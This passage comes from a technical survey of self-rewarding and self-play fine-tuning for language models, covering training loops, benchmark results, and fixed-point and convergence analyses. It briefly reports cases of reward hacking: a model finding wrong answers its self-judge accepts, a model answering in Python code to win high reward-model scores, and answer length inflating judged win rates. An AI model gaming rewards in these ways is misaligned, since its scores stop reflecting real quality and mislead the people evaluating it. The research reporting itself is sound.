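| M2 | M1 | 3,964 pairs that M1 wrote and graded | DPO |
| M3 | M2 | 6,942 pairs that M2 wrote and graded | DPO |

These are small numbers next to the 50,000 to 100,000 pairs in each round of SPIN.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a version without rejected answers. They expanded the SFT data with 11,254 answers that the model had given a perfect 5. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%, and no other configuration they tried did better. The model's top-rated answers were apparently of little use by themselves. Training also required worse answers for the model to move away from, as in SPIN.

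### Better answers and somewhat better grades

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues measured grading by counting how often the model ranked a pair of held-out Open Assistant answers in the same order as people had.

| Measure | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Not given | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
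| MT-Bench, overall | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

In early 2024, M3 had a win rate of 20.44% on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, above Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%). Those models are long out of date, but the improvement between rounds is still informative. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and, like GPT-4, they found that later models had a larger lead over the SFT baseline.

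The rise in agreement with human rankings is the more distinctive result, since a frozen reward model could not have produced it. Agreement rose by 3 points over the two self-judged rounds, although M2 and M3 received no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that general skill at following instructions carried over to grading. However, the seed examples had already raised agreement by 13.6 points, and some of the finer measures had stopped improving by the last round. M2 and M3 each ranked every answer as people did on 14.3% of prompts, and the answers that M3 scored a perfect 5 were the human favourite slightly less often than those M2 scored a perfect 5. There is some evidence for the virtuous circle, but only from two small gains on a test set from the same collection as the seed data.

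Mathematics and reasoning improved least. On AlpacaEval the win rate in this category did not improve, and on MT-Bench's reasoning questions M3 scored 4.80, below the SFT baseline's 5.30. Yuan and colleagues point out that few Open Assistant prompts involve reasoning, and conclude that their training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. The grading instructions may also be partly responsible, because an answer can earn credit for sounding like an AI assistant, while none of the five points is given directly for correctness.

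### Longer answers and lower benchmark scores

The average length of the model's AlpacaEval answers grew from 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the improvement, because judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The win rate rose by about 5 points in each round, while length grew by 42% from M1 to M2 and by 64% from M2 to M3. They don't report win rates adjusted for length, so readers can't tell how much of the gain would remain after adjustment. Their own blind comparisons don't settle this, since length can sway people too.

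They also ran nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which scores mostly fell.

| Test | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 51.48 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 |
| GSM8K | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
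| MMLU | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as roughly maintained. Many of the individual drops are small, and the one on GSM8K, about 34 of 1,319 questions, could be chance. However, scores on seven of the nine tests fell in both rounds, which is harder to attribute to chance. M3 still beat the SFT baseline on GSM8K, but on ARC-Challenge it scored below the base Llama 2 model, which scored 57.40.

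*Self-Rewarding Language Models* offers one explanation for the lower scores, which is that several of the tests are scored by checking which listed option the model finds most probable, while the training rewards written answers. This could explain the results on ARC, but not those on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to write the answer. The paper also cites earlier work at OpenAI in which RLHF lowered scores on similar tests, so the problem may not be specific to self-judgment.

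It is uncertain whether this already counts as drift, because Yuan and colleagues do not report how the model's average grades changed from round to round. The outside measures also conflict, since GPT-4 and the human readers preferred the later models but M1 scored higher on most of the standard tests.

### How much came from outside the loop

After the seed training, the model chose the winner of every training pair, without help from a person or an outside model. But the process still relied on several things that the model had not produced itself.

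| Outside input | Source | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 answered prompts | Open Assistant volunteers | How M1 answers |
| 1,630 grading examples | Model-written, filtered by human rankings | How M1 grades |
| Five-point instructions | The researchers, who tested them against human rankings | What earns a high grade in every round |
| New prompts | Llama 2-Chat 70B | What the model practises on |
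| Choice of checkpoint | Claude 2, on 253 validation prompts | How long each round of DPO lasts |

During DPO, Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with those of the previous checkpoint. If Claude 2 judged that the answers had become worse, they could stop training and keep an earlier checkpoint. Claude 2 labelled none of the training pairs, but its judgments could limit training in every round. The steady gains from M1 to M3 are therefore evidence about self-judged training with an outside check, and training without one might have done worse.

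The prompts from Llama 2-Chat were probably replaceable. That model was trained with more than a million human annotations, but here it supplied only prompts. When the researchers asked M1, M2 and M3 to write prompts instead, all three succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials. M2 and M3 tended to answer their own prompts as well, so the output would have needed some cleaning.

Leaving out the grading examples, a modest amount of human ranking data used only once, weakened the loop much more. Yuan and colleagues repeated the loop from a model trained only on the 3,200 answered prompts. It often failed to follow the scoring format, and when it did give a score, the score was usually 4. With so many ties and unusable grades, the same number of new prompts yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models still improved on the SFT baseline, but they fell far behind M2 and M3,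 and the gap widened with each round. Part of that gap may simply reflect the smaller number of pairs.

### Seeded and unseeded judges

Later methods vary in how much help the judge gets, and fall into three broad groups:

- **A seeded judge** learns to grade from examples that people or a stronger model supplied, as M1 did.
- **An unseeded judge** gets grading instructions but no training in how to follow them.
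- **Likelihood or majority rewards** involve no written judgment. A formula turns the model's own probabilities, or the agreement among its answers, into a reward.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used much more seed data to train a judge than Yuan and colleagues had. They wanted to make self-rewarding work for mathematics, where a single score for a long solution is hard to get right. Their model instead writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs and counts the wins. The best and worst candidates become a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the best one.

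To teach the model this kind of judging, the researchers trained a separate scorer on PRM800K, a set of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. OpenAI's o1 then wrote comparisons with explanations, and the researchers kept the slightly more than 4,000 that agreed with the scorer. From M1 to M4, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the smaller model's average by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.3. These averages are noisy because one of the six tests has only 30 questions. Since the model learned to judge from o1's comparisons, some of the improvement is also due to a stronger model.

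*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of an unseeded judge. Qwen3-8B compares its own answers to a prompt two at a time, several times per pair. The order is swapped in half the comparisons because language models often favour whichever answer comes first. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. To discourage padding, the method counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives a shorter winner extra credit. The model also receives a reward as a judge whenever a verdict fits the overall ranking. This reward measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge that always chose the more formal answer would be perfectly consistent.

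Training raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90%. Ou and colleagues also trained the same model with Yuan and colleagues' method, without either set of seed data, and its win rate was 51.29%. The drop from the untrained model is too small to show that the method did harm, but it clearly didn't help. Together with the 541 and 429 pairs in the original experiment, this result suggests that scoring answers one at a time depends on seed data, while comparing them may not.

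A judge trained without seed data still carries human influence. Yuan and colleagues started with a base model that could barely follow grading instructions, but Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B extensively, and before SERL its answers could beat GPT-4 Turbo's about half the time. Qwen3-8B had presumably learned much of what seed data used to teach.

Outside help can also enter through the judging instructions. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B judge its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They tried four versions of the instructions. Under the three less explicit versions, the model found wrong answers that the judge would accept, and its rewards diverged from its real success rate. The fourth version avoided this problem, and training with it improved performance by about 20%, as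 much as training with a program that checks the arithmetic. But Simonds and colleagues had used that program to find out which instructions worked, even though it supplied none of the rewards in the self-judged run.

Simonds and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, which makes their method a borderline case of self-rewarding training. Training cannot change the judge, so it is fixed like an anchor, but it has no information that the starting model lacked. They suspect that this is why performance levelled off in another of their experiments, on integration problems. Yuan and colleagues let the judge change with the model to avoid such a limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of its starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a baseline judge that answers yes or no to each proposed solution.

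Some methods combine self-judgment with an outside reward. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes a loop in which one model writes both the instructions and the answers. The method is data-free in that it uses no training prompts, but an external reward model still scores the answers. In some early runs, the model learned to get high scores from such a reward model by answering most questions in Python code. To curb this, the researchers added a self-assigned grade out of seven, given by a frozen copy of the starting model, with two of the points for the quality of the instruction. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

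### Confidence and majority votes as rewards

The last group of methods uses no written grades. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) divide these methods into those that reward certainty and those that reward agreement among several answers. They treat both as separate from self-rewarding as Yuan and colleagues use the term. Most of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of DPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group average, and makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less probable.

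Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards what they call self-certainty. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, this is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the model has no idea what comes next and grows as it becomes surer. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a model that gave one of them a 90% chance would score 0.51 at that point, and a model that gave it 99% would score 1.61. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is true. The method relies on the observation that language models tend to be less confident about things they don't know.

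Training with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems without answers raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with GRPO, which used the correct answers, raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, which neither version had trained for, the model scored 9.3% before training, 15.3% after Intuitor and 8.5% after GRPO. Zhao and colleagues say Intuitor matches GRPO in mathematics, though it was slightly behind on both mathematics tests. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies another variant, in which the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer, so its guarantees apply to a much simpler judge than the one Yuan and colleagues used.

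In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), majority voting determines the reward. The model answers each question 64 times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one is treated as correct. The model then trains on 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the majority answer and 0 for the others. If 30 of the 64 responses give 12 as the answer, 20 give 15 and the rest are scattered, the model learns to answer 12.

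With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, without their answers, so these figures measure how well a model adapts to a known set of problems. When they trained on only one of the tests, scores on the others also improved.

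It is surprising that training on majority votes works so well, because a vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the reward is wrong too. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose that the mistakes largely cancel out. Training adds up the parameter changes computed from many prompts and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In their measurements, a prompt's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. They looked at 76 prompts in one batch for which the majority answer was wrong, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

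On this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues found that the direction of the update stayed the same when they flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, but was lost when they flipped the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. Their result holds for each update they examined but not for a whole run, where training on correct answers still finished ahead.

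Recent work continues to apply majority votes in new settings. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with DPO, returning to the pair-based training used in the original loops. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that confidence can stop tracking correctness as training goes on. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds both kinds of reward brittle except in models specialised in mathematics.

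Majority voting also needs answers that a program can extract and compare. It could count how many responses to the Southampton question name cars and how many name buses, but it could not identify the best explanation. For open-ended writing, a self-judged loop still needs a judge like Yuan and colleagues', whose errors are less likely to cancel out. A preference for long answers, for example, pushes in the same direction on every prompt. Wilson and colleagues did not test a self-grading judge, but their account would predict the kind of steady growth in answer length seen between M1 and M3.

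## Where each loop stops changing the model

A fixed point is a model that another round of the loop leaves unchanged. Developers usually stop after a few rounds, well before the model reaches a fixed point, but the fixed point still shows the direction in which training moves the model. The derivations below assume that each round finds the exact optimum of its objective from unlimited samples and that the network can represent the optimal distribution.

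### SPIN stops at the demonstrations

Theorem 5.2 established that SPIN has a fixed point where the model matches the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues describe the route there in Theorem 5.4, which covers SPIN with the logistic loss. Take two answers to one prompt, $y$ and $y'$. In the training pairs, $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ the opponent's answer with probability $a=p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)$. The reverse happens with probability $b=p_{\text{data}}(y'\mid x)\,p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)$. If $g=f(x,y)-f(x,y')$ is the gap between their scores, the two answers contribute

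$$a\,\ell(g)+b\,\ell(-g)$$

to the loss, which is smallest at $g=\log(a/b)$. If a pair occurs three times as often in one order as in the other, for example, the best gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Substituting for $a$ and $b$ gives

$$f(x,y)-f(x,y')=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}.$$

A single scoring function, $f=\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\theta_t})$, satisfies this for every pair at once. SPIN's scores have the form $\lambda\log(p_{\theta_{t+1}}/p_{\theta_t})$, so the new model must be

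$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Self-play fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of answers that appear more often in the demonstrations than in the model's output, and to lower the probability of those that appear less often. The model stays the same when its distribution matches that of the demonstrations. If both distributions give every answer some probability, this is the only fixed point.

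The formula also shows how fast the model gets there. Taking logarithms, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt,

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\theta_{t+1}}}=\Big(1-\frac1\lambda\Big)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\theta_t}}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining mismatch by $1-1/\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Multiplier | Effect of repeated exact rounds |
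|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | The mismatch shrinks by a fifth each round |
| 2 | 0.5 | The mismatch halves each round |
| 1 | 0 | The model matches the demonstrations after one round |
| 0.5 | −1 | The model overshoots by the same amount forever |
| 0.1 | −9 | The model overshoots further every round |

The fixed point exists at every $\lambda$, but exact updates lead to it only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Chen and colleagues say that the process naturally converges to the demonstrations, but that claim is too strong without this condition. They also note that a smaller $\lambda$ means a larger change to the model, and that raising $\lambda$ near the end makes training more stable.

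The paper's own experiment used a value of 0.1 in its first three rounds. At that value, exact updates would have swung the model from one extreme to another, yet its average score rose steadily, probably because two epochs at a low learning rate left each round far short of its exact optimum. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction of the real training than to how far it went.

### A loop that rewards likelihood stops at its own favourite answer

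There is no single formula for self-judged loops, because the result depends on how the model judges. The easiest case to solve is the one that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(x,y)=\log p_t(y\mid x)$. The next model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_t(y\mid x)\big]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_t\big).$$

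This is the penalised objective behind DPO with a different reward, so its solution is again the old model multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\log p_t(y\mid x)\big)=p_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty here, the reverse of its effect in DPO. The paper is inconsistent, since its training loss and proofs use the DPO convention, where the exponent is $1+1/\beta$. The two conventions agree at $\beta=1$, the value in the example below.

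After $T$ rounds, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power $(1+\beta)^T$, so small differences between answers grow very quickly. At $\beta=1$, an answer that starts out twice as likely as another is four times as likely after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three.

A model trained on its own judgments stops changing when every answer it still gives has the same probability. It might give a single answer every time, or split its probability equally between two. An equal split is unstable, because any small lead for one answer grows in the next round. If one answer is the most likely at the start, the loop ends with the model giving only that answer. The loop can end on any of the answers, depending on the starting model, whereas SPIN ends at the same point whatever model it starts from.

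This movement of probability towards the answers that were already most likely is called sharpening. According to He and colleagues, majority votes and certainty rewards such as Intuitor's also sharpen the starting distribution. A majority vote does so differently, by multiplying the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor each round while leaving the other answers in the same proportion to one another. If the winner starts at 50% and the penalty strength is one, its probability rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three exact rounds.

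### An illustration with three answers

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the noise of real training. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with quality 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 by some outside measure. The model initially gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The demonstrations contain them in proportions 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the demonstrators usually gave the middling answer and only occasionally the best one. SPIN runs with $\lambda=2$ and the likelihood loop with $\beta=1$.

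| Round | SPIN: A, B, C | Mean quality | Likelihood loop: A, B, C | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.60, 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.23, 0.65, 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.40 |

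SPIN improves the model by moving probability from A to B, but it also halves the probability of C, the best answer, because the demonstrators wrote C less often than the model did. The likelihood loop makes the model steadily worse because A, the worst answer, was the most probable at the start.

Moving a fifth of the model's starting probability from the worst answer to the best reverses both results. The model then starts at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean quality of 0.73. The demonstrations are the same, so SPIN lowers the mean quality to 0.69 after one round and then towards 0.67. The likelihood loop raises it to 0.76, 0.83 and 0.92 in the first three rounds, and then towards 1.0.

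Neither update rule uses the quality figures. SPIN brings the model to the average quality of the demonstrations, so it helps in the long run only if the model starts below that average. The likelihood loop brings the model to the quality of its most likely answer, so it helps if that answer is better than the model's average answer.

For questions with one correct answer, the likelihood loop's final accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer was the model's most likely answer at the start. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the loop raises the model's accuracy on that question to 100%, but if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, the loop lowers it to zero.

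### What the convergence theorems guarantee

With finite samples, each round is only approximate, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* asks how reliably the likelihood loop still converges. The analysis centres on the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{p_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer that model $t$ finds most likely. For one prompt, this is the average number of samples needed before that answer turns up. It is 2 for a model that gives its favourite answer half the time, and 1 for a model that never gives anything else.

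The first theorem is about how often a single round fails, where failure means that the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For any algorithm that uses $n$ samples, there is a problem on which the failure rate is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from, and the formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. The proof constructs a deliberately hard problem. Most of its prompts carry no useful information, and on the rest one answer is only slightly more likely than a large number of others, so it takes many samples to detect the difference. The theorem shows that one round can fail badly from a diffuse starting model, not that it usually does.

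The threshold of one half matters because of greedy decoding, a common way to generate text that takes the most likely token at each step. Suppose the first token is "Buses" with probability 0.6 and "Cars" with probability 0.4. "Buses" begins two answers, each with an overall probability of 0.3, and "Cars" begins one, with 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "Buses" and so misses the most likely answer. It always finds an answer whose probability is above one half, because each token of that answer is the most likely at its step.

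The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. For any small $\delta$, it bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{s}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;(1+s)^{-(T-1)/2}\right],\qquad s=\sqrt{nc}.$$

The bound depends on two constants. The minimum confidence $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of its two most likely answers, again over all prompts and rounds. In the first run of the three-answer example, the model is least certain at the start, so both constants come from its starting probabilities, with $c$ equal to 0.5 and $\gamma$ equal to $\log(0.5/0.3)$, or about 0.51.

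The second term in the brackets, which contains the starting model's condition number, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 samples and a minimum confidence of 0.5, each extra round divides the term by about 8.5. This is why the paper claims that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, where a single round might fail.

That claim is weaker than it looks, because the minimum confidence covers every round, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never be larger than $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, and even endless iteration can at most halve the bound. A starting model with a large condition number also forces $c$ to be small, which makes the permanent term large. Assuming a reasonable minimum confidence therefore rules out most of the poor starting models that iteration is supposed to fix.

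This is a practical problem for long answers. If a model's most likely answer is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 4,000 samples, roughly the number of pairs in Yuan and colleagues' first self-judged round, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is about 3. For ordinary values of the margin and $\delta$, the bound on the probability is then above 1, so it rules nothing out. The theorem is more informative for short answers, such as the final number in a mathematics problem.

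The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the penalty very weak in the DPO convention that the proof uses. With 10,000 samples, $\beta$ would be about 0.01 and the exponent about 101, so a single exact round would put nearly all of the probability on the model's most likely answer. Further rounds can then help only by correcting errors caused by too few samples.

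The theorem also makes more routine assumptions, including that the set of available models contains the exact solution to the penalised objective. A second version of the theorem applies to linear softmax models, which score answers using a weighted sum of fixed features. According to the paper, extending the guarantee to transformers, the networks behind current language models, remains an open problem.

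### Greater confidence is not necessarily improvement

These theorems concern only the probability of the answer the model itself ranks highest. The proof first compares each new model with the answer the previous model ranked highest, and no step refers to correctness or human preferences. The three-answer example shows why this omission matters.

| Round | Condition number, first start | Quality, first start | Condition number, second start | Quality, second start |
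|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.61 | 2.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.53 | 2.13 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.45 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 0.92 |

The condition number falls in both cases, but quality falls in one and rises in the other. The model that starts with the better condition number ends up with the worst answer. A falling condition number shows that the loop is converging, but it would fall the same way if the model were becoming more certain of a mistake.

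*Why Self-Rewarding Works* partly concedes this. It describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and says they make the model internally consistent, which prepares it to learn efficiently afterwards. But the later rounds use the same reward, so they get no new information about quality. The starting model's influence fades only in that its initial confidence stops mattering, but its initial ranking of answers still determines where an exact loop ends.

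The paper's treatment of collapse has a similar problem. It says that uncontrolled growth in the condition number would signify model collapse, in which a model becomes narrow and overconfident. By the paper's own definition, however, such a model has a condition number close to 1, the lowest possible value. Keeping the number low therefore guards against a model that is too uncertain, but not against collapse onto a single answer, which is where the likelihood loop is heading.

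The paper also cites Yuan and colleagues' results as matching its prediction of large early gains followed by a plateau. But their model's AlpacaEval win rate rose almost as much in the second self-judged round as in the first, and they stopped there. Two rounds are too few to test the prediction.

### Why the most likely answer is often good

Likelihood rewards would be useless if a model's most likely answers were no better than its others. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that these rewards can work because training a model on its own output can make its existing knowledge easier to use, even though it cannot create information the model lacks. Scoring a given answer is straightforward, but finding the highest-scoring one may be extremely hard. For likelihood, the search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every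 instance. A model may therefore give its best answer a high score and still rarely produce it.

On this view, self-improvement saves computation. A developer could sample 50 answers to every question and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. Training the model on the selected answers lets it produce similar ones at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues analyse this method and another based on reinforcement learning, and call both sharpening. They use the term more broadly than the sense given above, to mean movement towards answers that score highly under any reward the model assigns itself, including a written judgment. They prove their theorems only for the special case where the reward is likelihood.

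How well best-of-N training works depends on coverage, the probability the starting model gives to the answers it should find. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand samples to appear, and the condition number measures this same quantity. Huang and colleagues prove that, among methods that sample a fixed number of answers per prompt, best-of-N training is essentially the best possible when coverage is good. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes work without good coverage.

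All of this assumes that high-scoring answers are good ones, which experiments have to test. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks by sampling 50 answers and keeping the most likely, which was often more accurate than greedy decoding. With the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, correct answers to problems in the MATH dataset were noticeably more likely on average than incorrect ones. Training some of the models on the selected answers also improved performance, so the benefit did not depend on repeated sampling at the time of use.

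*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result from reinforcement learning. Earlier unsupervised methods there mostly encouraged varied behaviour so that a program would explore. This method instead rewards confident outputs, and the model's reasoning improved with no outside supervision. These models resemble the second start in the three-answer example, at least on the tasks the researchers chose, but other tasks may resemble the first. He and colleagues likewise conclude that sharpening works when a model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it does not.

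Huang and colleagues' theory covers a single round, in which the reward and the penalty are both defined using the starting model $p_0$. With a likelihood reward and a penalty strength of one, the optimum is proportional to $p_0^2$, which gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 in the first example. Solving the same problem again gives the same answer, so training stops with some variety left. The likelihood loop reduces variety further because it replaces both the judge and the reference model after each round.

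If only the reference model were replaced each round and the starting model kept supplying the reward, the exponent would be 2, 3 and 4 after rounds one, two and three, instead of 2, 4 and 8. With a likelihood reward, a frozen judge therefore slows convergence on the most likely answer but doesn't prevent it.

If the judge changed each round but the penalty always referred to the starting model, the result would depend on the penalty's strength. With a strength of two, the exponent would rise and level off at 2, leaving A at 0.66, but with a strength of one or less, the exponent would grow without limit. A strong enough penalty preserves some of the original variety, although it still favours whichever answer the starting model preferred.

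### What changes when the reward is a written grade

Yuan and colleagues' model graded answers, and an answer's grade can differ from the model's probability of producing it. One exact round still multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the total to one, so the model stops changing when every answer it still gives receives the same reward. If the reward is likelihood, those answers must be equally probable, which in practice leaves one exact wording. Several very different answers can remain under grading if they all score the same. Two answers to the Southampton question, one about buses and one about cars, might both receive a 5 and stay in their original proportion.

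A good judge can also reverse the starting model's ranking. Suppose a frozen judge grades A, B and C as 3, 4 and 5, and the penalty strength is one. For the first starting model, the probability of C rises from 0.20 to 0.53 after one round and 0.93 after three, and mean quality rises from 0.61 to 0.98. The likelihood loop lowered the same model's mean quality to 0.41. If the judge instead gave A the 5 because it sounded more confident, A would end up the most probable answer here too. If the judge gave all three answers a 4, the model would already be at a fixed point. Yuan and colleagues' unseeded model came close to this case when it gave most answers a 4 and produced few usable pairs.

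Where the loop ends depends on which answers the judge grades highest, not on its overall accuracy. A judge could rank most ordinary pairs correctly and still give its top grade to a few bad answers. With enough rounds, training would then move the model towards those answers if it could produce them. Yuan and colleagues report 81.7% agreement with human rankings for their last model. Such agreement on ordinary pairs is a good sign for the first few rounds, but it is weaker evidence about where the loop ends.

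The change in answer length suggests that likelihood is a poor stand-in for Yuan and colleagues' judge. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so a reward based on the whole answer's probability tends to favour short answers. Their model's answers more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, so the judge's written grades evidently did not favour short answers, and a theorem about likelihood may not describe their loop.

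The example with fixed grades also leaves out how self-rewarding training can change the judge, since the same parameters produce both the answers and the grades. At a true fixed point, the updated judge must give equal grades to all the answers the model still produces. There may be many such points. The judge could improve and lead the model to better answers than the original judge would have chosen, or it could come to prefer whatever the model already writes. The model might also never settle, if each change in its answers shifted the grades again. Which of these happens depends on how skill at answering carries over to grading, and neither the likelihood theorems nor the sharpening account gives a formula for that.

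## Why anchored self-play can still become unstable

Anchored self-play can become unstable even though its target, the demonstrations, stays the same. Under the formula for exact rounds, each round brings the model closer to the demonstrations whenever the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is above one half. But real training has a limited number of samples and steps, and researchers who ran SPIN for longer found that its results became erratic.

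### Scores that rise and then fall

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran SPIN for five rounds on Mistral-7B with 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat200k. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, did the same with zephyr-7b-sft-full, the starting model of the original experiment. The papers propose repairs called SPACE and T-SPIN, respectively. The table gives average scores over ten tests, but the papers used different tests, so the averages are comparable only for the same starting model.

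| Method and model | Start | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
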